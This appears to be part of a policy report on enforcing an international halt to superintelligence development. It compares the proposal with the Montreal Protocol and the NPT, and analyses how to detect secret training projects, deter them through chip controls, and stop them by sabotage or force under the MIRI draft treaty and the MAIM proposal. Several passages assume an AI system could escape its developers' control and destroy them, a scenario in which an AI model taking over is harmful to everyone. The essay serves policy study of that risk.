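The 1987 Montreal Protocol phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and aerosol cans and to clean electronics. Its negotiators faced the same difficulty with traces. According to OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), the restrictions on trade with non-parties developed as follows for the main CFCs and for halons, which are used in fire extinguishers:

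| Type of trade | What the parties did |
|---|---|
| The chemicals themselves | Banned imports from 1990 and exports from 1993 |
| Products containing them, such as refrigerators | Listed six categories in 1992, with a year to ban imports |
| Products made with them but not containing them, such as electronics | Decided in 1993 that a ban was impractical |

Duncan Brack, who has studied the protocol's trade rules, notes that a non-party was exempt from the restrictions if it supplied data showing that it followed the limits and the parties found that it did. A similar exemption in an AI agreement would suit Taiwan, which could probably comply more easily than it could sign.

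*Non-Party Trade Provisions in Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (2023) distinguishes two purposes of these trade provisions: persuading countries to join and stopping outsiders from profiting from other countries' restraint. According to Brack, the Montreal Protocol's negotiators later disagreed about which mattered more.

Membership grew from about 30 when the protocol took effect in 1989 to 163 by late 1997. The 24 countries still outside had only about 120 million people between them, and none produced or used much of the chemicals. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

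South Korea is the best evidence that the trade rules helped. Its factories supplied 52% of its CFCs in 1990, up from 36% a year earlier, and it could probably have become self-sufficient. It also expected switching to cost more than any aid it would receive. But it had exported $13.5 billion of electronics in 1989, and the protocol allowed for a future ban on electronics made with CFCs. South Korea joined in 1992, perhaps because of this threat, a year before the parties decided that they could not enforce such a ban.

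The threat of trade restrictions did not persuade most developing countries to join the Montreal Protocol. Apart from Mexico, very few joined before a 1990 meeting in London, where the parties agreed to create a fund to cover developing countries' extra costs. India and China had said they would join only with such help. The fund began with $160 million for three years and added $80 million for those two countries. The OECD concludes that nobody can separate the effect of the trade restrictions from that of the money, but that together they were a strong incentive. Once India and China had joined, countries still outside had far fewer partners to trade with. In 1993, the parties also stopped subtracting exports to non-parties from their own consumption totals, which gave exporting countries a reason to persuade their customers to join.

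Later evidence suggests that trade conditions can also change behaviour after countries join. *Trade, Emissions, and Environmental Spillover* finds that new regional trade agreements increased the use of ozone-depleting chemicals relative to the protocol's targets, unless the agreements contained rules on those chemicals.

States would have to give up more under an AI halt than they did under the Montreal Protocol. Substitutes for CFCs were cheaper than expected, and some companies saved money by switching. Existing AI models could replace more advanced ones for many everyday purposes, but a government that wants superintelligence has no substitute for it. The protocol also gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, which did little harm because they used few CFCs. Ten extra years to train prohibited models could defeat an AI agreement, so poorer countries would need some other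 concession, such as money or computing power.

### The nuclear bargain and India's exemption

The NPT offers civilian nuclear technology to states that promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections. The five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise to share this technology and to negotiate towards disarmament. Most countries had no serious plans for a bomb and gave up little by joining.

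India, Pakistan and Israel thought they would give up much more by joining. Each had dangerous enemies, and power stations could not replace the security its government expected from nuclear weapons. India also objected that the treaty let five countries keep their weapons because they had tested one before 1967.

Countries could also get these rewards without joining the NPT. Before the treaty existed, France had helped Israel build its reactor at Dimona, and Canada had supplied India with a research reactor for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974. The main exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates export rules. The group did not agree to require inspections of all of a customer's nuclear facilities until 1992, 22 years after the NPT took effect. Before then, a country could often buy equipment for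 an inspected power station while running a secret or uninspected weapons programme at other sites.

The stricter rule hurt India, which by the mid-2000s was so short of uranium that some of its reactors were running well below capacity. In 2005, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed on a deal. India would separate its civilian and military facilities, open 14 of its 22 power reactors to inspection and continue its voluntary pause in nuclear testing. The United States would persuade the NSG to let India trade. The group, which decides by consensus, granted the exemption on 6 September 2008 after resistance from several members, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand.

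The deal gave India the main commercial benefit of the NPT without requiring it to join or give up its weapons. This made the joining condition harder to meet, because membership now offered India far fewer exclusive benefits but still required it to disarm. Critics added that importing fuel for power stations would leave more of India's own uranium for bombs. Supporters replied that denying India nuclear trade for three decades had not disarmed it, and that the deal placed more of its reactors under inspection. Both sides had a point, but the deal did more to manage India as a permanent outsider than to persuade it to join.

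The exemption also set a precedent. Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it, although China later sold it more reactors. No state is known to have left the NPT because of India's deal. A large country may refuse to join an AI agreement because it expects an exemption later. If a government thinks there is an even chance that the coalition will eventually sell it chips anyway, the offer of chips in return for joining is worth much less to it. Countries with large markets have the most reason to expect this.

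### Whether the rules favour those already ahead

The NPT's division between nuclear powers and everyone else still causes resentment, and Belfield accepts that critics could make the same complaint about his agreement. The MIRI draft is fairer in one respect, because its limits on training would also apply to the United States and China. But those two countries would control its Executive Council, and they already have most of the chips and the best models. A cap on training would leave other countries permanently behind unless the parties shared what they had.

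The United States met a related objection in 1946, when its Baruch Plan proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were in place, and the Soviet Union, which had no bombs, rejected the plan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that plans to concentrate advanced AI in an international monopoly face some of the same obstacles.

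Governments have recently made similar complaints about access to AI. The abandoned Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let 18 close American allies import chips freely while limiting most other countries, including Poland and Switzerland. The European Commission publicly objected that the rule divided EU members. In July 2025 the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India and South Africa as well as China and Russia, called for AI governance centred on the United Nations, with wider access and support for developing countries. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said at Davos in January 2026 that his country was working with other democracies to avoid a choice between "hegemons and hyperscalers" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies). None of these statements responded to a proposed cap on training, but they suggest that such governments would ask for computing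 power and a real share in decisions in return for joining.

A coalition could meet some of these demands. Trager and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose board reserves seats for the countries currently most advanced in nuclear technology, so a country that catches up can gain a seat. They also warn that powerful states may stay out if the rules give them too little influence. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency measures, which would burden members less than a halt, and lifting the restrictions once researchers can make advanced AI safe. One possible condition for lifting them is a globally monitored AI project. A promise to share the project's results would give poorer countries a reason to wait, but only if they trusted the states making the promise.

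### Home-grown chips and competing sellers

A refusal to sell chips gives outsiders a reason to make their own. Belfield replies that existing export controls already have this effect and that self-sufficiency is years if not decades away. This is a good reply for nearly every country except China, which is already building its own supply chain. India's nuclear industry shows that denial can push a country to develop its own technology and still hold it back. When Canada ended its cooperation after India's 1974 nuclear test, India learned to build reactors of the same type without help, but it still ran short of fuel. An offer of reliable supply might persuade some governments not to spend billions on chip factories. But after four years of changing American rules, a cautious buyer might want its own factory even if it joined the agreement.

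Coalition members also compete for customers. The seller keeps all the profit from a chip shipment, while every country shares the risk. If the United States refused to supply an outsider, Huawei might offer its own chips, and Washington could then decide it would rather US companies made the sale. Trager and colleagues describe a "no undercut" policy in existing export control groups, under which members try to keep a buyer refused by one of them from buying from another. These groups leave the final decision to each government, which gives members wide discretion, as China's reactor sales to Pakistan show. A binding treaty could be stricter, but it would still need members willing to punish an important supplier.

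### States that expect a decisive gain

Some governments may believe that the first country with superintelligence will dominate all the others, which would make offers of computing time and trade access trivial by comparison. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that rivals could still make a deal while they do not know who will win. Most governments would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources to a 20% chance of having everything, because they value the first 20% more than any later 20%.

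Suppose a government values a share s of the prize at √s, so that a quarter of the prize is worth half as much as all of it. If it thinks it has a probability p of winning everything, it will accept any guaranteed share larger than p². Two rivals that each put their chances at 50% would each settle for just over 25%, leaving almost half the prize to bargain over. If both are overconfident and put their chances at 80%, each demands at least 64%, and no division can satisfy both.

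A shared fear of ASI would make a deal easier. If both overconfident rivals also thought the winner had a 50% chance of losing control of its system and being destroyed by it, each would put its own chance of enjoying the prize at only 40%, and would accept a safe 16% share of it.

The promise to share is hard to enforce, because once one side has won, it no longer has a reason to keep it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the same point and therefore calls for a binding agreement in advance. But nobody has shown how to bind a state that has become more powerful than all the others combined. A halt avoids this problem as long as it lasts, since no side wins.

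Denying chips to states outside the agreement also makes them easier to persuade, because a government with little computing power is less likely to win the race to superintelligence and so gives up less by joining. Rewards and trade penalties are therefore most likely to work on states that could not have built superintelligence soon anyway, and least likely to work on a government that already has plenty of chips, expects to win and does not believe it could lose control of its own system.

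## Detecting and stopping a project outside the agreement

A government that expects to win the race to superintelligence may refuse every offer to join. The coalition could then try to stop its project by sabotage or force, but only if it finishes before the outsider does:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < breakout time

Breakout time is the time between an outsider's decision to build a prohibited system and the system's completion. If the outsider already has its chips in a working data center, this is little more than the length of the training run. On the assumptions used earlier, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about ten months on 10,000 H100s and one month on 100,000. Suppose the coalition needs three months to find the project, two to agree on a response and one to carry it out. These six months would let it stop the 10,000-chip project about four months before completion,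 but the 100,000-chip project would have finished about five months before the coalition could stop it.

Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous system would take, so 10^26 FLOP is only an example. Better training methods would also shorten the run. If training became three times as efficient each year, the ten-month run would take about five weeks after two years.

The coalition has more time to act if an outsider still has to build its data center. Elon Musk's company xAI took about four months to build one for 100,000 chips in 2024, which was unusually fast. The coalition therefore gains most by detecting a project while the outsider is still buying chips or putting up buildings.

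Destroying all AI chips would make breakout time much longer. Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might then need a decade or more to build the necessary infrastructure, and other governments would easily notice the effort. They decided against destroying the chips because the world would lose the permitted uses, and because they think monitoring can work.

### Finding a project without inspectors

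The MIRI draft would require members to open a suspected site within 24 hours once the United States and China had agreed on an inspection, but non-parties would have no such duty. They could also camouflage their sites, whereas members would promise not to hide anything from one another's satellites. The draft encourages members to spy on non-parties but does not require it, because Scher and colleagues expect fear of ASI to be enough motivation.

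They rated how well different methods would help one country check another's chip clusters. The ratings are judgments, not measured detection rates. These are the methods that could work without the host government's help:

| Method | 10,000 H100e | 1,000 H100e | 100 H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful | Somewhat useful | Little use |
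| Electricity use | Very useful | Little use | Little use |
| Intelligence sources and interviews | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |
| Watching the black market | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |
| Whistleblowers | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful |

Sales records from chip designers and server makers show who bought chips over the past few years. Scher and colleagues expect that even a secret government project will have bought most of its chips through traceable channels at some point. The records become less reliable once a buyer resells the chips. Epoch AI's central assumption is that investigators find only a quarter of smuggled computing power.

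Satellites can detect large data centers by their substations, cooling equipment and heat. Epoch AI used these signs to study the Horinger site in China, but its owners were not trying to hide it. A government that wanted secrecy could put its chips in an old factory that already used a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to every aluminium smelter to rule this out, but a coalition could not do so in a country that refused to admit the inspectors.

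Electricity use is hard to hide at the largest scale. A site with 100,000 H100s needs about 120 megawatts, and the transmission lines for that much power show up even in public satellite images. Burying the lines would take a long time, and satellites could see the digging.

A secret project also needs researchers, electricians, cooling technicians and suppliers, any of whom might talk. The draft treaty offers asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Scher and colleagues expect many people to come forward, because governments would adopt such a treaty only if fear of AI were widespread. That reasoning is weaker for a country that has not joined and whose citizens do not share that fear.

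Several imperfect methods can work well together. If three methods each have an independent 50% chance of finding a project, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.5)³ = 87.5%

The real figure would probably be lower, because one precaution can defeat several methods. Chips on a guarded military base are harder to photograph, and the people who work there are harder to recruit as informants.

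Finding a data center also does not reveal what its chips are doing. Power use, heat and network traffic give some clues from outside, but Scher and colleagues think reasonable assurance probably requires cameras, inspectors or special mechanisms on the chips. An earlier version of the draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, presumes that any unauthorised AI development above the limits aims at ASI. The coalition would therefore not have to prove the outsider's intentions, but it would still need evidence that the training was happening.

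### Why Scher and Thiergart would track chips

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) recommend tracking chips from the factory rather than relying on a search for secret data centers. They assume the cheater is a wealthy government willing to divide its chips among many sites.

A cluster of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, as much as roughly 5,500 American homes. A government could hide one among the world's data centers, because about 500 of them already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity and most data center electricity goes to uses other than AI. Twenty such clusters contain 100,000 chips. If splitting a training run of 10^26 FLOP among them raised the compute it needed by 30%, the run would take about 40 days instead of a month.

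Small clusters will also become harder to spot as chips improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that computing power per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a cluster with the same computing power would use a tenth of the electricity in five years. This is one reason the MIRI draft restricts research into more efficient chips.

By contrast, fewer than 20 factories make the world's AI chips. A coalition that controlled those factories could record each chip as it left and later check that it was still where the buyer said it was. Inspectors would also have less reason to enter sensitive government data centers that contained no AI chips.

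Even an incomplete count of chips is useful, because the number missing limits what a hidden project can do. If the coalition could not account for 3,000 H100s, a secret run of 10^26 FLOP on those chips would take nearly three years, so the coalition would know roughly how long it had to find them.

This works only for chips whose production and sale the coalition can trace. The coalition would have to reconstruct the movements of older chips from sales records, and it could only estimate the output of a factory in a country outside the agreement, such as China. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend monitoring data center construction as well.

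### When a threat is enough

The coalition would prefer not to act at all. If an outsider expects to lose its project, it may decide not to start. Let q be the chance that the coalition detects the project, and e the chance that it then stops it in time. B is what the outsider gains if the project succeeds. C is what it loses if the coalition stops the project, including wasted money and any further punishment. The threat deters the outsider if

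qeC > (1 − qe)B

which is the same as

qe > B ÷ (B + C)

If the gain is four times the loss, qe, the chance of detection multiplied by the chance of effective action, must exceed 0.8. If each chance is 90%, the product is 0.81, which barely meets this condition. If the chance of detection is below 80%, even a military response that is certain to work is not enough.

A leader who expects ASI to bring permanent dominance may value success at a hundred times the loss from failure. To deter that leader, the coalition would need a better than 99% chance of detecting and stopping the project, which no intelligence service could promise. If the leader also believes that a rival will otherwise get there first, they expect to lose by staying out, which makes the project even more attractive. The risk of losing control of the system lowers B, but only if the leader takes that risk seriously.

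Withholding chips changes the calculation more reliably. If the outsider thinks its chance of success without interference is only p, its expected gain falls from B to pB. If B is four times C and p is a quarter, the expected gain equals the loss, and qe only has to exceed 0.5. With fewer chips, the outsider also takes longer to finish, which gives the coalition more time to find it, and it cannot easily replace any chips the coalition destroys. Withholding chips also limits a leader who ignores threats.

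### The MIRI draft's protective actions

Article XII of the MIRI draft lists "protective actions" that members may take against any state or group, including non-parties, that is building ASI or is about to. Except in emergencies, members must first try trade restrictions, asset freezes, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They may then sabotage the project with cyberattacks, intercept or seize chips, and finally use military force to destroy hardware or disable facilities.

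The draft requires any action to be necessary, proportionate and based on credible evidence. Members must limit harm to civilians and may not use the threat of ASI as a pretext for taking territory or changing a regime. The acting state must explain publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop, and it must end the operation once the threat is gone.

A single member may act without the Executive Council's prior approval. This shortens the decision stage, which matters if only a month is available, but it also makes mistakes and abuse more likely. The Council reviews the action afterwards and can respond if it finds it unjustified. Since the Council decides by consensus, the United States or China could presumably block a finding against itself.

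A departing state faces the same threat under Article XII if it refuses to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment during its notice period and then races towards ASI. Scher and colleagues mention a stronger safeguard, though few large powers would find it attractive. Members would keep important AI infrastructure in other countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if the owner left.

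Most treaties leave the possible use of force unstated. Scher and colleagues state it so that a government that sees ASI as beneficial knows what to expect. Stating it is useful only if that government believes the coalition will act.

### Deterrence through mutual sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that rival states could restrain each other even without a treaty. Hendrycks directs the American non-profit Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the threat of nuclear retaliation.

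Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that a state that alone possessed ASI could dominate its rivals and perhaps overcome their nuclear deterrents. The rivals could not trust it to hold back, so they would try to sabotage its project before completion. Sabotage would probably succeed, because frontier data centers are huge and hot, AI companies have weak security, and chip supply chains are fragile. If both sides know this, neither has much to gain from racing to build ASI.

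MAIM's main red line is what its proponents call an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop their successors without human researchers. States would respond to a violation in stages, starting with covert sabotage and moving towards physical attack if the project continued. They would talk regularly about what they considered unacceptable, allow some inspection, and avoid hardening their data centers against attack. States could keep improving their AI as long as they stayed below the red line, whereas the MIRI draft would forbid such improvements.

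Critics doubt that the red line is clear enough. Wildeford points out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that MAD has an obvious trigger, a nuclear attack. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that AI takes over research gradually, so a state could advance in small steps that never seem to justify an attack. Once the research was fully automated, little time might remain to respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. They also say that most projections give a recursion months or years to produce ASI, which would leave time for sabotage. Some vagueness is therefore tolerable, but a foreign government may struggle to tell how much of a company's research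 its AI systems are doing, whereas damage to a power grid is visible to everyone.

Because projects are hard to observe, the timing condition is hard to meet. Jason Ross Arnold, another critic, warns that poor visibility and sudden advances could catch governments off guard. MIRI points out that the proposal is circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but they need inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies already watch rival AI projects, and that poor visibility would cause trouble in any race to ASI. Both claims are plausible, but neither shows that the agencies would see enough to know when to act.

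Even a well-timed attack may only delay a project, because developers can restart a damaged training run from an earlier saved copy. An essay from MIRI notes that Stuxnet, a computer worm that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In the same essay, David Abecassis reports that no combination of spying, cyberattacks and missile strikes halted AI development in the war games he had seen. Those games are a small sample of imagined conflicts, but they support a low value of e.

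Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, make the related objection that a state loses about as much by giving up its AI programme as by having a rival destroy it, so it may as well try. In the formula, C is then just the wasted investment. A coalition could increase C by threatening targets unrelated to AI, but MIRI warns that this would make a wider war more likely. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage is useful even if it does not stop the rival, because it slows the project and forces the rival to spend money on protection. This defends MAIM as a way to gain time, which is a weaker claim than that it deters.

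*Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence as one possible strategy but sees similar limits to it. It argues that deterrence would slow AI progress rather than halt it permanently. It also warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, states could threaten only missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that attacks based on poor intelligence could start a war, but they argue that an unrestrained race would create the same danger and that agreed steps of escalation would reduce it.

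MIRI prefers to draw the line earlier, at chip production or large concentrations of compute, and its draft does this by limiting clusters and training runs. It is much easier to observe an outsider buying 10,000 chips than automating its research. But an early line also covers projects that are not yet dangerous. Many existing models already exceed the draft's training limit, so few governments would consider bombing a data center a proportionate response to training another such model. The coalition would probably have to meet early violations with milder measures and reserve force for much larger projects.

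### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

MIRI presents North Korea and Iran as examples of how governments can respond when a country seeks dangerous technology. Israel's attacks on reactors in Iraq and Syria are also useful test cases because they were quick and destroyed their targets.

Iraq bought its Osirak reactor openly from France, so it was easy to detect. Israel bombed it in June 1981, before it began operating. Iraq then expanded a secret programme to enrich uranium, and inspectors discovered its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. Historians disagree about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Saddam Hussein more determined to build one. UN inspectors dismantled the programme, but they had access only because Iraq had lost the war.

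The Syrian case fits the timing condition better. Syria began building a reactor in its eastern desert around 2001, with North Korean help. American analysts had seen the building in satellite images but not recognised it as a reactor. In March 2007, Israel obtained photographs taken inside the building, and in September it destroyed the building, shortly before the reactor was ready. Syria did not retaliate and is not known to have rebuilt it.

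Israel took about six months to get from the photographs to the attack. That would be fast enough to stop a ten-month training run if the coalition discovered it near the start, but far too slow to stop a one-month run. The attack also worked because Syria had only one reactor and could not replace it without foreign help. A non-party with one data center and no source of new chips would be in a similar position.

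Other countries knew about North Korea's nuclear program but did not stop it, so in the formula q was close to 1 and e was close to 0. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006, which left more than three years to act. The United States had considered bombing the country's main nuclear site in 1994, but feared a war that would devastate Seoul, which is within range of North Korean artillery. The Security Council imposed sanctions after the 2006 test, but North Korea carried out five more tests by 2017.

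The Stuxnet computer worm damaged Iran's uranium enrichment programme around 2010, but Iran replaced the centrifuges and later expanded the programme. The 2015 nuclear deal limited enrichment under inspection until the United States left in 2018. Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the United States joined nine days later, partly to disable the underground plant at Fordow. The strikes badly damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but international inspectors lost access to the bombed sites and could no longer verify the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

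On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, in a larger campaign that killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The two rounds of attacks suggest that attacks may have to continue for years against a state that keeps its experts and materials. They also show how an effort to stop a weapons programme can become a wider war, which the MIRI draft's ban on regime change is meant to prevent.

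An AI project may be harder to destroy than a nuclear one. A government that expects an attack can copy the trained model, the project's most valuable product, to another site, and chips are easier to move than a reactor. But a state without a chip factory cannot make replacements, whereas Iran could build its own centrifuges. An attack on a data center is therefore much more effective if the coalition already controls the supply of chips.

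### Force against a state that broke no treaty

Iran and Syria belonged to the NPT, and North Korea had signed it before leaving, but a state that never joined an AI agreement would break no promise by training a large model. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits the use of force against other states, with two main exceptions: the Security Council can authorise force, and a state can defend itself under Article 51 "if an armed attack occurs".

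The MIRI draft relies on self-defence, on the grounds that ASI could emerge so fast that members might have to act first. Many lawyers accept force against an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer accept it against a danger that may develop later. The usual test for using force before an attack comes from the *Caroline* affair, a nineteenth-century dispute between Britain and the United States. It requires a need so urgent that it leaves no other choice and no time to deliberate.

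A training run fits this test badly because it is not an armed attack, and the government behind it may not intend to hurt anyone. Supporters of early action could argue that nobody could defend themselves once ASI existed, so the last chance to stop it should count as the moment of imminent danger. This argument assumes that the project would probably cause a catastrophe. A country outside the agreement would reject that assumption, and other governments might too.

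Governments have reacted inconsistently to past attacks. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the Osirak attack as a clear violation of the Charter. Few governments protested when Israel destroyed the Syrian reactor. The Council passed no resolution condemning the June 2025 strikes on Iran, though many governments called them illegal. An attack may be politically easier when other governments stay silent, but it is not necessarily lawful.

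The parties cannot solve this problem among themselves. They can promise not to treat one another's protective actions as aggression, as the draft requires, but a non-party has made no such promise. Article 103 of the UN Charter also gives duties under the Charter priority over those under other treaties. A state that joined and later left would be a harder case, since it once accepted that Article XII would still apply after withdrawal, though it could argue that its consent ended when it left.

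Some cyber sabotage does too little physical damage to count as force, so it raises a different legal question. International law lets a state respond to another's unlawful act with measures that would normally be illegal, but the coalition could not use this justification against an outsider that has broken no rule. It could instead plead necessity, a narrow defence for states that have no other way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. Necessity might excuse a limited cyberattack, but not an unlawful war.

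A Security Council resolution would avoid most of these difficulties, but any of the five permanent members could veto it. The coalition might still act without a resolution and accept the legal and political consequences. Doing so would also set a precedent that others could abuse, since any government could bomb a rival's data center and claim to be preventing ASI.

### When the outsider has nuclear weapons

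Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when foreign governments attacked their nuclear sites. If the United States and China formed a coalition, seven other nuclear-armed states might stay outside it: Russia, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Any of them could threaten to answer an attack on its data centers with nuclear weapons. A state might also mistake such an attack for the start of a larger one, especially if it cut off power or communications that the state's armed forces used.

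The credibility of the coalition's threat to strike depends on how dangerous the coalition thinks the project is. Suppose a government thinks the project has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and that a strike would halve this risk. The strike is then worthwhile only if it adds less than five percentage points of risk of an equally terrible war. If the coalition shared MIRI's much higher estimates of the danger from ASI, it could justify a greater risk of war. But if the outsider thinks the coalition's leaders privately put the danger at 1%, it will expect them to back down.

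The coalition would have safer options against most of these seven states. None of them can make leading AI chips on its own, so the coalition could limit their projects by refusing to supply chips and sabotaging smuggling attempts. Chips they already own would remain a problem, particularly in the richer countries.

China would be much harder to stop if it stayed outside the agreement, because it has nuclear weapons and its own chip factories. An American-led coalition could not credibly threaten force or fully control China's chip supply.
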